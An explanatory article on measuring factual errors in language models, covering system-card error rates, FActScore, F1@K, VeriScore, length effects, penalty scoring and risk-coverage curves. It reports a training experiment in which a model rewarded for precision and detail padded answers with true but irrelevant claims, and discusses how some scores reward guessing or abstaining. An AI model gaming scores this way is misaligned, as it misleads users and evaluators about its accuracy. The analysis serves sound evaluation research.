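OpenAI has not settled on one set of measures. Its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) covers three sets of difficult prompts. One is representative of ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts, another comes from conversations in which users flagged errors, and the third contains medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI reported the percentage of claims "across responses" that contained an error, which suggests that it pooled the claims from all responses. It also reported the percentage of responses with at least one error. It found significant improvements over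 GPT-5.3 Instant on all three sets.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to ChatGPT, uses the same prompt sets and both rates. OpenAI wrote that the updated GPT-5.6 Sol had "factual error rates" roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. For GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, the reduction was over 60% on the medical, legal and financial prompts and roughly 30% on the others.

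OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reported a response-level comparison on financial, medical and legal prompts. Responses with at least one error were 68% less common with Sol and 62% less common with Luna than with GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI also meant the update to make Sol's answers more direct and leave out unhelpful detail. Answers with less detail usually make fewer claims, so some of the 68% reduction could come from brevity.

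Shorter answers probably explain only a small part of the reduction. On HealthBench, a test of health conversations, Sol's answers averaged 1,514 characters, compared with 1,922 for GPT-5.5 Instant. If the number of claims had fallen by the same 21% on the factual prompts, a reduction of about 59% would remain unexplained. On the version of HealthBench for clinicians, Sol's answers were 4% longer. HealthBench's prompts differ from the factual prompts, and character counts are only a rough measure of the number of claims.

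OpenAI's main system cards for its two latest generations, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, report the response-level error rate on user-flagged conversations and how often the model repeated the specific error the user had flagged, but not a claim-level rate. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra made substantially fewer than Sol, especially at the fastest settings with the least reasoning.

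The new measure is based on whether a model repeats an error that mattered to a real user, so extra claims on other subjects don't affect it. But a model can avoid repeating the error either by getting the fact right or by leaving it out, and both count as successes.

OpenAI reported how many claims GPT-5 made per response, but none of these later cards gives that number in its text. Without it, a lower response-level error rate could mean more accurate claims, fewer claims or both. There is no sign that Astra's answers got shorter in general. On HealthBench, they averaged 1,760 characters, compared with 1,764 for Sol.

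## How biographies and other long answers are scored

Academic benchmarks for long answers face the same differences in claim count, and some publish the count or build it into the score. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern that most of these benchmarks follow. The models it tested are long out of date, so its results are only of historical interest, but researchers still use the method.

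### FActScore, step by step

Min and colleagues chose 183 people with Wikipedia pages, some famous and some obscure, and prompted each model with "Tell me a bio of" followed by the person's name. They removed responses in which the model declined to answer. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, then split each biography into claims, which the paper calls "atomic facts", and human annotators corrected its output.

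A second group of annotators compared each claim with English Wikipedia and marked it as supported, not supported or irrelevant. A biography's score is the number of supported claims divided by all its claims, and a model's FActScore is the average over the biographies it wrote. FActScore therefore measures factual precision with equal weight for each biography, regardless of how many claims it contains. The average excludes people the model declined to write about.

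Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also automated it. A program finds relevant Wikipedia passages for each claim and prompts a language model to label the claim true or false. For each of the three models that people had scored, the best automated version came within two percentage points of the human score.

Min and colleagues used the automated version to score 12 models' biographies of 500 other people. The official software's PyPI page, *FActScore*, lists the results. The last two columns below are calculated from those results and are approximate because the score is an average over biographies.

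| Spring 2023 | People it wrote about | Claims per biography | FActScore | Supported claims per biography | Unsupported claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 60.8 | 73.1% | 44 | 16 |
| ChatGPT | 84% | 37.0 | 71.6% | 26 | 11 |
| Vicuna 13B | 77% | 50.9 | 46.6% | 24 | 27 |
| Alpaca 13B | 100% | 16.6 | 47.7% | 8 | 9 |

Vicuna and Alpaca are the same size and share a base model, and their scores are about one point apart. But a typical Vicuna biography had three times as many supported claims as an Alpaca one, and three times as many unsupported claims. GPT-4 scored only slightly above ChatGPT, although it gave about 18 more supported claims per biography. A second automated grader put ChatGPT half a point ahead of GPT-4, so the order of those two depends on the grader.

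Min and colleagues knew about this limitation. They recommended publishing the abstention rate and the average number of claims along with the score.

### How abstention and brevity raise the score

In the human-checked results, ChatGPT wrote biographies for 85.8% of the names and scored 58.3%, while InstructGPT wrote them for nearly all of the names and scored 42.5%. If every declined biography counted as zero, ChatGPT would score 50.0% and InstructGPT 42.3%, and the gap would shrink from 16 points to 8. Zero is a harsh score for a response with no false claims, but the calculation illustrates how much the rule for abstentions matters.

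The effect is larger if a model declines the hardest names, as it ideally would. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Suppose a model has 80% precision on 70 famous people and 16% on 30 obscure ones. It scores 61% if it writes about everybody and 80% if it declines the obscure people, with no change in its factual knowledge.

Brevity can also raise a model's score, because models tend to put their most reliable claims first. Min and colleagues found that precision was clearly lower in the later parts of a biography for all three models that people had checked. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured this for OpenAI's GPT-4o in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. Precision was 97% in the first sentence of its biographies, 92% in the second, and 91% over everything after the first. If GPT-4o had stopped after two sentences,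 it would have scored about 94%, three points more than for the full text.

Short answers score well only if the model keeps the claims it is most confident in. In one experiment in *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025), a model trained to prefer the shortest of several answers made very few claims, but its FActScore precision was still poor.

### The length penalty

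The official FActScore software penalizes very short biographies. If the number of claims, *n*, is below a threshold γ (gamma), the software multiplies the biography's score by exp(1 − γ/*n*). The default γ is 10 claims, or about two sentences.

| Claims in the biography | Share of the score it keeps |
|---|---|
| 3 | 10% |
| 5 | 37% |
| 8 | 78% |
| 10 | 100% |
| 15 | 100% |
| 60 | 100% |

A one-sentence biography with five correct claims therefore scores 37%, while a two-sentence one with ten correct claims scores 100%. The penalty has no effect beyond ten claims, so it treats a biography with 15 claims the same as one with 60. Alpaca 13B makes about 17 claims per biography, so it would usually avoid the penalty. According to PyPI's page, the penalty rarely changes the order of models unless some of them consistently write extremely short answers.

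The results from 2023 don't include the penalty. The software returns the score both with and without it, so anyone who compares a new score with a 2023 result has to use the score without the penalty.

They also have to check how the software identified abstentions. Automatic detection is off by default, and users can add their own rule. In a copy of the code on uithub, one built-in rule counts a response as an abstention if it starts with "I'm sorry" or contains "provide more" anywhere. That rule would wrongly exclude from the average a biography that says a philanthropist helped hospitals provide more beds.

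### How F1@K rewards longer answers

A minimum length doesn't help a reader who wants a thorough answer. In 2024, Jerry Wei (not the Wei of the SimpleQA paper) and colleagues proposed a score that rewards detail up to a chosen amount. They introduced it with LongFact, a set of prompts that call for several paragraphs, and SAFE, a program that checks each claim with Google searches.

The score, F1@K, combines precision with recall, which measures how much of the expected information an answer contains. Nobody can list every fact that a good answer might include, so the evaluator chooses a number *K* of supported claims that counts as complete. For an answer with *N* claims, of which *S* are supported:

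- Precision: P = S / N
- Recall: R = S / K, or 1 if S is larger than K
- F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S is 0

The last formula is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two values, so an answer needs both high precision and high recall to score well.

Suppose one model writes a short answer in which 19 of 20 claims are supported, and another writes a long answer in which 64 of 80 are.

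| | Short answer (19 of 20) | Long answer (64 of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Recall at K = 64 | 0.30 | 1 |
| F1@64 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Recall at K = 20 | 0.95 | 1 |
| F1@20 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The long answer scores almost twice as high as the short one at K = 64 but lower at K = 20. The order changes between K = 22 and K = 23. The right value of K can't be determined from the answers, so whoever sets K also decides which model scores higher.

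Bang and colleagues cite the original LongFact results, in which Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of the models tested, 92.8%, but an F1@64 of only 73.5. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest F1@64, at 95.0. Calculating from Haiku's scores gives roughly 39 supported claims per answer, well short of 64. GPT-4 Turbo's score fell from 95.0 to 66.4 when *K* rose from 64 to 178.

F1@K also encourages guessing. When *S* is below *K*, the formula simplifies to 2S / (N + K), and adding a claim raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being right is more than half the current score. The short answer has an F1@64 of 0.45, so adding any claim that is at least 23% likely to be true would raise its expected score. A model that followed this rule would add many false claims and still improve its score. Plain accuracy rewards guessing similarly on short questions.

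### How evaluators choose K

*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) uses F1@K but sets *K* separately for each kind of task, as the median number of claims per response across all the models tested. *K* was 32 for LongFact, 26 for biographies and 11 for ordinary conversations that users had shared.

This is more reasonable than asking for 64 claims in every answer, but it makes a model's score depend on which other models are in the test. If an evaluator adds a few wordy models, *K* rises and the scores of terse models fall, even though their answers haven't changed. Song and colleagues acknowledge that F1@K favours longer outputs and can penalize short, direct answers. In their test, the newer of two versions of GPT-3.5 wrote about 9 sentences per response and scored 43.5 on average, while the older one wrote about 16 and scored 56.0. They attribute the newer version's lower score to its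 shorter responses.

This method is called VeriScore, and later users have set *K* differently. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims rather than of all claims, which gives a lower *K*. If the median response had 30 claims and the median number of supported claims was 20, the short answer in the example would score 0.76 with *K* = 30 and 0.95 with *K* = 20. The long answer would score 0.89 in both cases. Two papers that report VeriScore can therefore rank the same models differently.

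In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem by not using *K*, which they call "semi-arbitrary". They report precision and the number of supported claims separately. This doesn't produce a single ranking, but it lets readers see whether a model gained precision by giving less information.

### What happens to precision as answers grow

Models that write answers of different lengths usually differ in other ways too. Zhao and colleagues isolated the effect of length by asking one model, GPT-4o, for biographies of about 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words and changing nothing else in the prompt. They used the 183 people from FActScore, then repeated the experiment with 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus.

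For biographies, precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500, so the share of false claims rose from 5.5% to 9.5%. If the number of claims grew in proportion to the number of words, a 500-word biography had nearly nine times as many false claims as a 100-word one, and about 10.5% of the claims in the additional 400 words were false. Precision for the other subjects fell less, from 98.1% to 96.9%.

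Zhao and colleagues then tested three explanations. One, suggested by Min and colleagues, was that early mistakes lead to later ones, as when a model gets a person's profession wrong and then invents a career to match. Zhao and colleagues put an error in the first sentence of each biography, such as a wrong birth date for Harrison Ford, and had GPT-4o continue from there. Precision in the rest of the biography was 91.2%, compared with 90.8% after the original sentence. An error made the next claim only slightly more likely to be wrong and had no detectable effect on claims after that.

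A wrong birth date is a weak test of whether errors spread, however, because few later claims depend on it. A model that confused two people might get everything wrong. The result still suggests that ordinary errors of detail don't spread through a biography.

The second explanation was that a model becomes less accurate simply because it has already written a lot of text. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write about a person's early life and then write 200 words about their career. The precision of the career section stayed between 92.2% and 92.5% whether the first part was 100 or 400 words long. The result was similar when the first part was about personal life instead.

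The remaining explanation is that the model runs out of facts it can produce reliably. Zhao and colleagues compared 400 words on one topic, such as early life, with 400 words split evenly between two topics. Both conditions covered the same topics, so neither condition had easier material. GPT-4o's precision was 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points higher when the text was split between two topics. For early life and career, for example, precision was 88.3% with the split and 86.0% without it.

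This supports the third explanation and is what the threshold account of short answers would predict. Asking for more words has the same effect as asking more questions, because in both cases the model has to use claims it is less sure of. Zhao and colleagues say the evidence is indirect, because they couldn't observe what GPT-4o knew. They also tested only one model, and the size of the effect could be different for others.

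When two models write answers of different lengths, part of the difference in their precision therefore comes from length. For GPT-4o, precision changed by about four points over a fivefold range of answer lengths, so a gap of 20 points would need another explanation.

### Padding with easy claims

Length lowers precision when the extra claims are harder than the earlier ones. Adding claims that are nearly certain to be true raises precision, just as it improves a pooled claim-level rate. It also raises recall until the number of supported claims reaches *K*. Adding ten trivial truths to the short answer above would bring it to 29 supported claims out of 30, raising precision from 95% to 97% and F1@64 from 0.45 to 0.62.

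Sometimes the program that extracts the claims does the padding itself. Song and colleagues found that SAFE turned a description of Longwood House, where Napoleon lived in exile, into four overlapping claims:

- It is a place.
- It is a Napoleonic museum.
- It is one of the best Napoleonic museums.
- It is one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world.

If the description is right, the model gets credit for four claims instead of one or two. SAFE also extracted "3.2 is a number", which is true whatever the model was writing about.

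VeriScore is designed to prevent this at the extraction stage. It extracts claims that describe a specific event or state, with the details needed to check them, and skips opinions, advice and fiction. When Song and colleagues showed people claim lists from both programs, people preferred VeriScore's list 93% of the time. VeriScore's approach removes much of the overlap, but a model can still add true, specific claims that nobody asked for.

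Chen and colleagues saw this happen during training. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, to reason before answering, and rewarded it according to VeriScore's checks. The reward had up to three parts: precision, the number of supported claims ("detail"), and relevance, which a language model assessed by judging whether the answer was better than one from the original model. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o, as a separate judge, preferred the trained model's answer to the original's.

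| What the reward included | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No such training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |

The model with the best precision and the most supported claims gave the worst answers, according to the judge. Chen and colleagues found that its responses included general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about him, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

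Anyone who saw only the first three columns of results would pick this model, so publishing the number of claims along with precision isn't enough to catch padding. Adding relevance to the reward lowered precision by a few points, but the judge, a language model, rated the resulting answers above the original model's. No people checked these results.

A different fix is to give important claims more weight. Suppose a user asks who designed a building, and the answer names the wrong architect and adds 19 correct claims about the building. Its precision is 95%, although it is useless to the person who asked. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) tracked FActScore precision claim by claim through answers that got the key information wrong. Precision started low and rose as the answers went on, so the error affected the score less in longer answers. The paper's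 own measures rank claims by importance so that such errors count for more.

GAMUT, the benchmark in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026), scores each answer against a list of checks for the question instead of counting the model's claims. A language model labels each check as met, partly met, missed or contradicted. A met check earns 1 point and a partly met check earns half a point. A contradicted check subtracts 2 points and counts as two checks in the denominator.

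For example, on a list of ten checks, an answer that meets six and omits the other four scores 6/10, or 0.6. An answer that meets eight and contradicts the other two scores (8 − 4) / (8 + 4), or 0.33. Extra facts about immigration law would earn nothing, because no check asks for them. A model could still invent details without penalty, as long as they don't contradict any of the checks.

Even with a fixed list, a longer answer has more chances to mention what the evaluator is looking for. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) measured this by asking two models for concise, default and detailed answers to 406 clinical scenarios, and found that scores rose with length. The researchers used the average gain per character to adjust the scores of ten models to a common length. They note that asking for detail changes what a model writes as well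 as how much, so the adjustment may remove some real differences in quality. The benchmark measures clinical reasoning rather than hallucination, but evaluators could adjust a precision score in the same way.

### Checking errors that depend on length

All of these scores rely on a program to classify claims as supported or not, and such programs make more mistakes on some claims than on others. Zhao and colleagues had three people with full internet access check 786 claims from biographies. FActScore's automatic checker matched the majority verdict on 70% of the claims, SAFE on 84%, and the checker Zhao and colleagues built for their study on 89%.

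FActScore's checker did worst mainly because it checks claims only against the person's Wikipedia page. One biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty mentioned that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. The film's page confirms this, but Flaherty's doesn't, so the checker marked the claim as unsupported. Longer biographies probably contain more of these side details. If so, measured precision would fall with length even if the model made no additional errors.

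Splitting the text into claims can also remove the context needed to check them. For example, "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford" can't be checked in isolation because it doesn't name the film. SAFE, VeriScore and the checker built by Zhao and colleagues are designed to make each claim self-contained before checking it.

That checker searches Google when Wikipedia doesn't support a claim, which should catch most cases like Flaherty's. But its verdicts differed from people's on 11% of the claims, and the drop in precision that Zhao and colleagues measured was only four points. Obscure claims are harder for a model to recall and harder for a checker to confirm, so some of the drop could be due to the checker. The experiment with one and two topics has the same weakness.

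A claim scored as unsupported may still be true. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims from several kinds of long answers with search results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 3%, and were inconclusive for the other 42%. VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported, so a reader who subtracted the precision from 100% would get a hallucination rate of 45%, although there was evidence against only 3% of the claims.

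Many of the undecided claims may well be false, but some are only hard to look up. One was that people in Japan had encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, and no search result mentioned both things together. Longer claims are harder to confirm, and claims averaged 12 words in explanations for a general audience, compared with about 7 in biographies. A model that writes careful explanations could therefore score lower than one that lists names and dates, even if both are equally accurate.

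### Long answers from reasoning models

On short questions, reasoning models can hallucinate more because they answer more often. Chen and colleagues looked for a similar difference in long answers. They compared QwQ-32B with Qwen 2.5 32B, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, on the same six benchmarks. In each pair, only the first model has reasoning training. They didn't hold the number of claims constant, but they published the number of supported claims.

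| Average of six benchmarks | Precision | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 51.4% | 21.9 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 38.3% | 27.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.0% | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 44.7% | 27.0 |

Like o3 on OpenAI's PersonQA test, QwQ made more correct claims than its counterpart, but a larger share of its claims were false. Dividing supported claims by precision suggests that it made about two thirds more claims in total. This is a rough estimate because both numbers are averages (for Llama-3.1-8B, the same method gives 52 claims, but the actual count was 46). Still, GPT-4o lost only four points of precision when its biographies became five times as long. If QwQ behaves at all similarly, the extra length explains only a small part of its 13-point drop.

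Length explains even less for R1, a reasoning model, which gave fewer supported claims than V3 and was also less precise. On LongFact, the two models were almost equal in detail, with 42 supported claims for R1 and 43 for V3, but R1's precision was clearly worse, at 65% compared with 75%. Similarly, QwQ's biographies had about as many supported claims as Qwen's (10.7 and 10.1), but their precision was only 15.5%, compared with 26.5% for Qwen's.

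Chen and colleagues suspect that the cause is reinforcement learning aimed at mathematics and coding, which doesn't reward a model for getting facts right. Their training experiment is consistent with this. When they rewarded the small Llama model for precision and relevance, it also learned to reason at length before answering, and its precision rose by 23 points. It made about 13% fewer claims, but that can't be the main reason for the improvement, since it gave more supported claims than before and half as many unsupported ones.

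OpenAI's 2025 tests of GPT-5's long answers included prompts from LongFact and FActScore. Because OpenAI used its own o3 grader instead of the original checkers, its error rates can't be compared with the FActScores from 2023 or the precision figures from Chen and colleagues, even where the prompts are the same.

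## How to compare models that answer different amounts

Even with the same questions and the same grader, two models are hard to compare if one answers more than the other. Evaluators can combine right and wrong answers into one score, compare the models at equal attempt rates, tell the models in advance the penalty for a wrong answer, or correct for length. None of these methods works for every purpose, and most need more data than developers usually publish.

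### The F-score

Wei and colleagues gave SimpleQA a single score that combines accuracy with the share of attempted questions that the model got right. Their F-score is the harmonic mean of the two, the same kind of average as F1@K for long answers. With *C* correct answers, *A* attempts and *T* questions, it simplifies to

F = 2*C* / (*T* + *A*) = 2 × accuracy / (1 + attempt rate)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% of the questions right and attempted 65%, so its F-score was 57.8 / 1.65, or 35%.

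Suppose a model guesses at a question it would otherwise skip, with a chance *p* of being right. The guess adds 1 to *A* and, on average, *p* to *C*, so the expected F-score becomes 2(*C* + *p*) / (*T* + *A* + 1). This is higher than before if *p* is greater than *C* / (*T* + *A*), which is half the current F-score.

Wei and colleagues warn that the F-score makes guessing worthwhile when a model is at least 50% sure, and they prove this in an appendix. The proof is correct, but the problem is worse than they describe, because the threshold is half the model's F-score and so can't exceed 50%. It was 17.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and only 4% for Claude 3 Haiku, which had an F-score of 8.2%.

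If Sonnet had guessed at the 35% of questions it skipped and got one in five right, it would have given 7 more right answers and 28 more wrong ones per 100 questions. Its F-score would have risen from 35.0% to 35.9%.

Models with similar F-scores can also make very different numbers of errors. Wei and colleagues point out that a model can score 30% by answering every question and getting 30% right, or by attempting fewer questions and getting 80% of those right, which amounts to 19% of all questions. The first model gives 70 wrong answers per 100 questions and the second about 5.

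Later tests still use the F-score. *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (2025), for example, reports it for a multilingual benchmark, along with the shares of correct, incorrect and unattempted questions. Readers can calculate any other score from those shares.

### A penalty for each wrong answer

Wei and colleagues' penalty score, which includes the net score as one case, avoids the F-score's loophole. If a correct answer scores 1 point and a wrong one loses λ (lambda) points, an answer with a chance *p* of being right scores *p* − λ(1 − *p*) on average. Abstaining scores zero, so answering is better on average if *p* is greater than λ / (1 + λ).

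| Penalty λ | Answering pays above |
|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0% |
| 1 (net score) | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

Unlike the F-score's threshold, this one doesn't fall when a model does badly. A model's total is positive only if the share of its attempts that are correct is above the threshold, and none of the models that Wei and colleagues tested in 2024 got 90% of its attempts right.

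The choice of score can change which of two models ranks higher. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o had a higher F-score than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (38.4% against 35.0%) but a much lower net score (calculated as −23 against −7).

AA-Omniscience uses the net score, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge an awkward consequence. A model that abstained from every question would score 0, which would have placed it 4th of the 36 models they first tested. They call this a limitation but note that no model came close to abstaining throughout. (MiniCPM5-1B has since done so.)

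Ranking the model 4th is defensible if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, because the 33 models below it then did more harm than good on these questions. But the 4th-place model would be useless to someone who wants answers.

A large penalty also makes scores hard to average across tests, because at λ = 9 one wrong answer cancels nine right ones. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent scale that keeps the numbers small. If the required confidence is τ (tau), a correct answer scores 1 − τ, a wrong one scores −τ and an abstention scores 0. At τ = 0.85, a correct answer scores 0.15 and a wrong one scores −0.85, which is the same ratio as a λ of about 5.7.

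Someone still has to choose the penalty, and no single value suits every use. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing an acronym's meaning does less harm than inventing an elevator's capacity limit.

### The break-even penalty

Readers can avoid choosing a penalty by calculating the one at which two models tie. If one model gives *x* more right answers and *y* more wrong ones than the other, it scores higher only when the penalty λ is below *x* / *y*. The figures below are calculated from published results, per 100 questions.

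| Model that answers more | Model that answers less | Extra right | Extra wrong | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini (SimpleQA) | 2 | 49 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (SimpleQA) | 9 | 25 | 0.38 |
| o3 | o1 (PersonQA) | 12 | 17 | 0.71 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon (AA-Omniscience) | 12 | 12 | about 1 |

On PersonQA, o3 is a better choice than o1 only if a wrong answer does less than about 0.71 times as much harm as a right answer does good. That threshold assumes OpenAI's hallucination rates are shares of all questions. If they are shares of attempts, o3 gave 20 more wrong answers than o1 per 100 questions, and the threshold is 0.60. Under either threshold, o3 might suit someone who checks every answer, but o1 is almost certainly better for someone who can't.

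Astra and Argon are so close that rounding in the published scores could put their break-even penalty anywhere from 0.9 to 1.2. At the other extreme, o4-mini is preferable only if the reward for a right answer is at least about 25 times the penalty for a wrong one.

Some pairs of models have no break-even penalty. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than gpt-5-main, so it scores higher at any penalty.

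The calculation needs only the shares of right and wrong answers, but it compares the models at whatever thresholds their developers gave them. It doesn't show which model would do better if both were equally cautious.

### Comparing models at equal attempt rates

A risk–coverage curve makes that comparison possible. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) defines coverage as the share of predictions that a system keeps, and selective risk as the error rate among them. For a closed-book test, these are the attempt rate and the per-attempt rate. An evaluator draws the curve in four steps:

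1. Have the model answer every question, and record its confidence in each answer.
2. Sort the answers from most to least confident.
3. Keep the surest 10% and calculate their error rate, then do the same for the surest 20%, and so on up to 100%.
4. Plot the error rate against the share kept.

The invented model, tested on 30 easy, 20 medium and 50 hard questions, has an error rate of 5% at 30% coverage, 19% at 50% and 54.5% at 100%. These are points on a single curve of error rate against coverage. A developer who lowers the threshold for answering moves the model along this curve, while a gain in knowledge shifts the whole curve. A model whose curve is lower than another's everywhere is better at every level of caution. If the curves cross, the better model depends on how many questions the user needs answered.

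The curve depends only on how confidence ranks the answers, so overstated confidence doesn't change it if the order stays the same. Asking the model for its confidence takes little computation, but if it reports 95% confidence in half its answers, the evaluator can't rank those answers against each other. Repeating each question and counting matching answers separates them better but multiplies the computation needed.

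Researchers often reduce the curve to a single number, the area under it. In practice, this is the average of the error rates for the model's most confident answer, its two most confident answers, and so on up to all of them. Suppose a model gives four answers and one is wrong, so its accuracy is 75%. If the wrong answer has the lowest confidence, the error rates are 0%, 0%, 0% and 25%, which average 6%. If it has the highest, they are 100%, 50%, 33% and 25%, which average 52%.

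The area depends on how much a model knows as well as on the ranking. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) isolates the ranking by subtracting the area for an ideal ranking, which drops every hallucination before any correct answer. But two models can then score the same even if one knows far more. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) also reports error rates at 80% and 90% coverage, which are easier to interpret than the area and closer to how people use a model.

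The method also works on parts of long answers. *SpanUQ* (2026) scores the uncertainty of short spans of text and compares the scores with human judgments. Dropping the most uncertain 20% of spans cut the error rate among the rest from 18.6% to 10.5%. That means about half of the dropped spans were correct.

Some benchmarks publish calibration error, which measures how far a model's stated confidence is from its actual success rate. It can't replace these curves. As Kalai and colleagues note, a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has a perfect calibration error of zero.

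Comparing two models only on the questions both answered favours the more cautious one. Suppose models A and B can each answer 50 questions correctly on a 100-question test, with each model's 50 drawn independently at random. A answers only its 50, and B answers all 100. On the 50 questions both answered, A makes no errors and B gets about half wrong, although both can answer the same number correctly.

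A risk–coverage curve depends on how the model's confidence is measured as well as on the model itself, so a better confidence measure can improve the curve without any change to the model. Users also get the model at the attempt rate its developer chose, which may be far from the rate at which the evaluator compares it with a rival. Marking each model's normal attempt rate on its curve would show how it performs for users as well as how it compares at other rates.

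### Why published totals cannot settle o3 against o1

Outsiders can't draw these curves without a confidence score for each answer, but they can calculate limits on where the curves could lie. If PersonQA's rates are per question, o3 gave 59 right answers and 33 wrong ones per 100 questions, while o1 gave 47 right and 16 wrong. To match o1's attempt rate of 63%, o3 would have to withhold 29 of its 92 answers.

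| o3 cut to 63 answers | Right | Wrong | Per-attempt rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 29 withheld answers are wrong | 59 | 4 | 6% |
| 17 of the 29 are wrong | 47 | 16 | 25% (same as o1) |
| The 29 are a random selection | 40 | 23 | 36% |
| All 29 are right | 30 | 33 | 52% |

All of these figures are calculated, not measured. If OpenAI's published rates are per question, o3's error rate at o1's attempt rate could be anywhere from 6% to 52%, compared with 25% for o1. If they are per attempt, the range is 0% to 52%, compared with 16% for o1.

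The extremes are very unlikely, since o3's confidence would have to rank right answers above wrong ones almost perfectly, or almost perfectly backwards. On the per-question reading, o3 would match o1 if 59% of its 29 least confident answers were wrong, compared with 36% of all its answers. That seems achievable, because models' confidence helps predict which answers are right. So o3 may well have been as reliable as o1 at the same level of caution, but we can't confirm this from the published totals.

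Instructing both models to guess would be an easier way to compare them at equal attempt rates. It would show which model knows more, as it did for GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, but not which is better at recognizing its own mistakes.

### Announcing the cost of an error

If a test doesn't state its penalty for wrong answers, a model can't take that penalty into account when deciding whether to answer. Kalai and colleagues argued in a September 2025 preprint that evaluations reward guessing, and in a 2026 paper in *Nature* they proposed "open-rubric" tests, which state the scoring rule alongside the question. A model could then guess when there is no penalty for errors and decline to answer when the penalty is large, much as students do in exams.

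Kalai and colleagues expect separate hallucination tests to change little, because developers select models using the main benchmarks, where abstaining never scores better than guessing. They therefore want the instructions in those benchmarks to state a penalty for wrong answers.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" identifies only one influential benchmark that gives some credit for uncertainty, WildBench, and even that one may reward fabrication. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 points out of 10 to a response that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with problems such as hallucinations. "I don't know" could therefore score below an invented answer.

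Kalai and colleagues tested the effect on incentives using the check in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The table gives each model's SimpleQA score, multiplied by 100, first without the check and then with it.

| | Accuracy, bare question | Accuracy, rule announced | Penalty of 1, bare question | Penalty of 1, rule announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 71 → 73 | 43 → 52 | 46 → 55 |
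| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 50 → 51 | 5 → 28 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 49 → 51 | 2 → 21 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 46 → 47 | 7 → 14 | 14 → 17 |

The check lowers every model's accuracy when the question is asked without the rule. When the rule is announced, the check raises the score in every case, including at penalties of 3 and 9.

This is weaker evidence for announcing the rule than it seems. When errors carry no penalty, the instructions tell the model never to abstain, so the researchers replaced the check with one that picks the better of two answers. The small gains in the second column of scores come from choosing between answers, not from abstaining. With a penalty of 1, the check's advantage is at least as large when the penalty is unannounced, so most of the incentive to reduce hallucinations comes from the penalty rather than the announcement.

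Announcing the rule does have a separate benefit, because models without the check also score higher when they know that errors cost something.

Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model could do well on a test that announces a penalty for wrong answers and still guess freely in ordinary conversations. Their three grades also have no place for a hedged answer such as "I would guess". The scoring rule gives models an incentive to abstain when they are unsure, but, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes, it doesn't ensure that a model can accurately estimate its chance of being right.

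Other trials give a mixed picture of how well models follow stated rules. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) summarizes several of them:

- In a 2025 trial with multiple-choice questions, leading models refused more often as the penalty grew, but they didn't maximize their expected score. They chose better when they could work out the answer, their confidence and the expected score as separate steps.
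- RiskEval, by Wang and colleagues (2026), found that abstention hardly changed as the stated penalty rose. Applying a threshold afterwards to the confidence that the models stated did improve the results.
- I-CALM, by Zong and colleagues (2026), found that models responded far more to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for errors.

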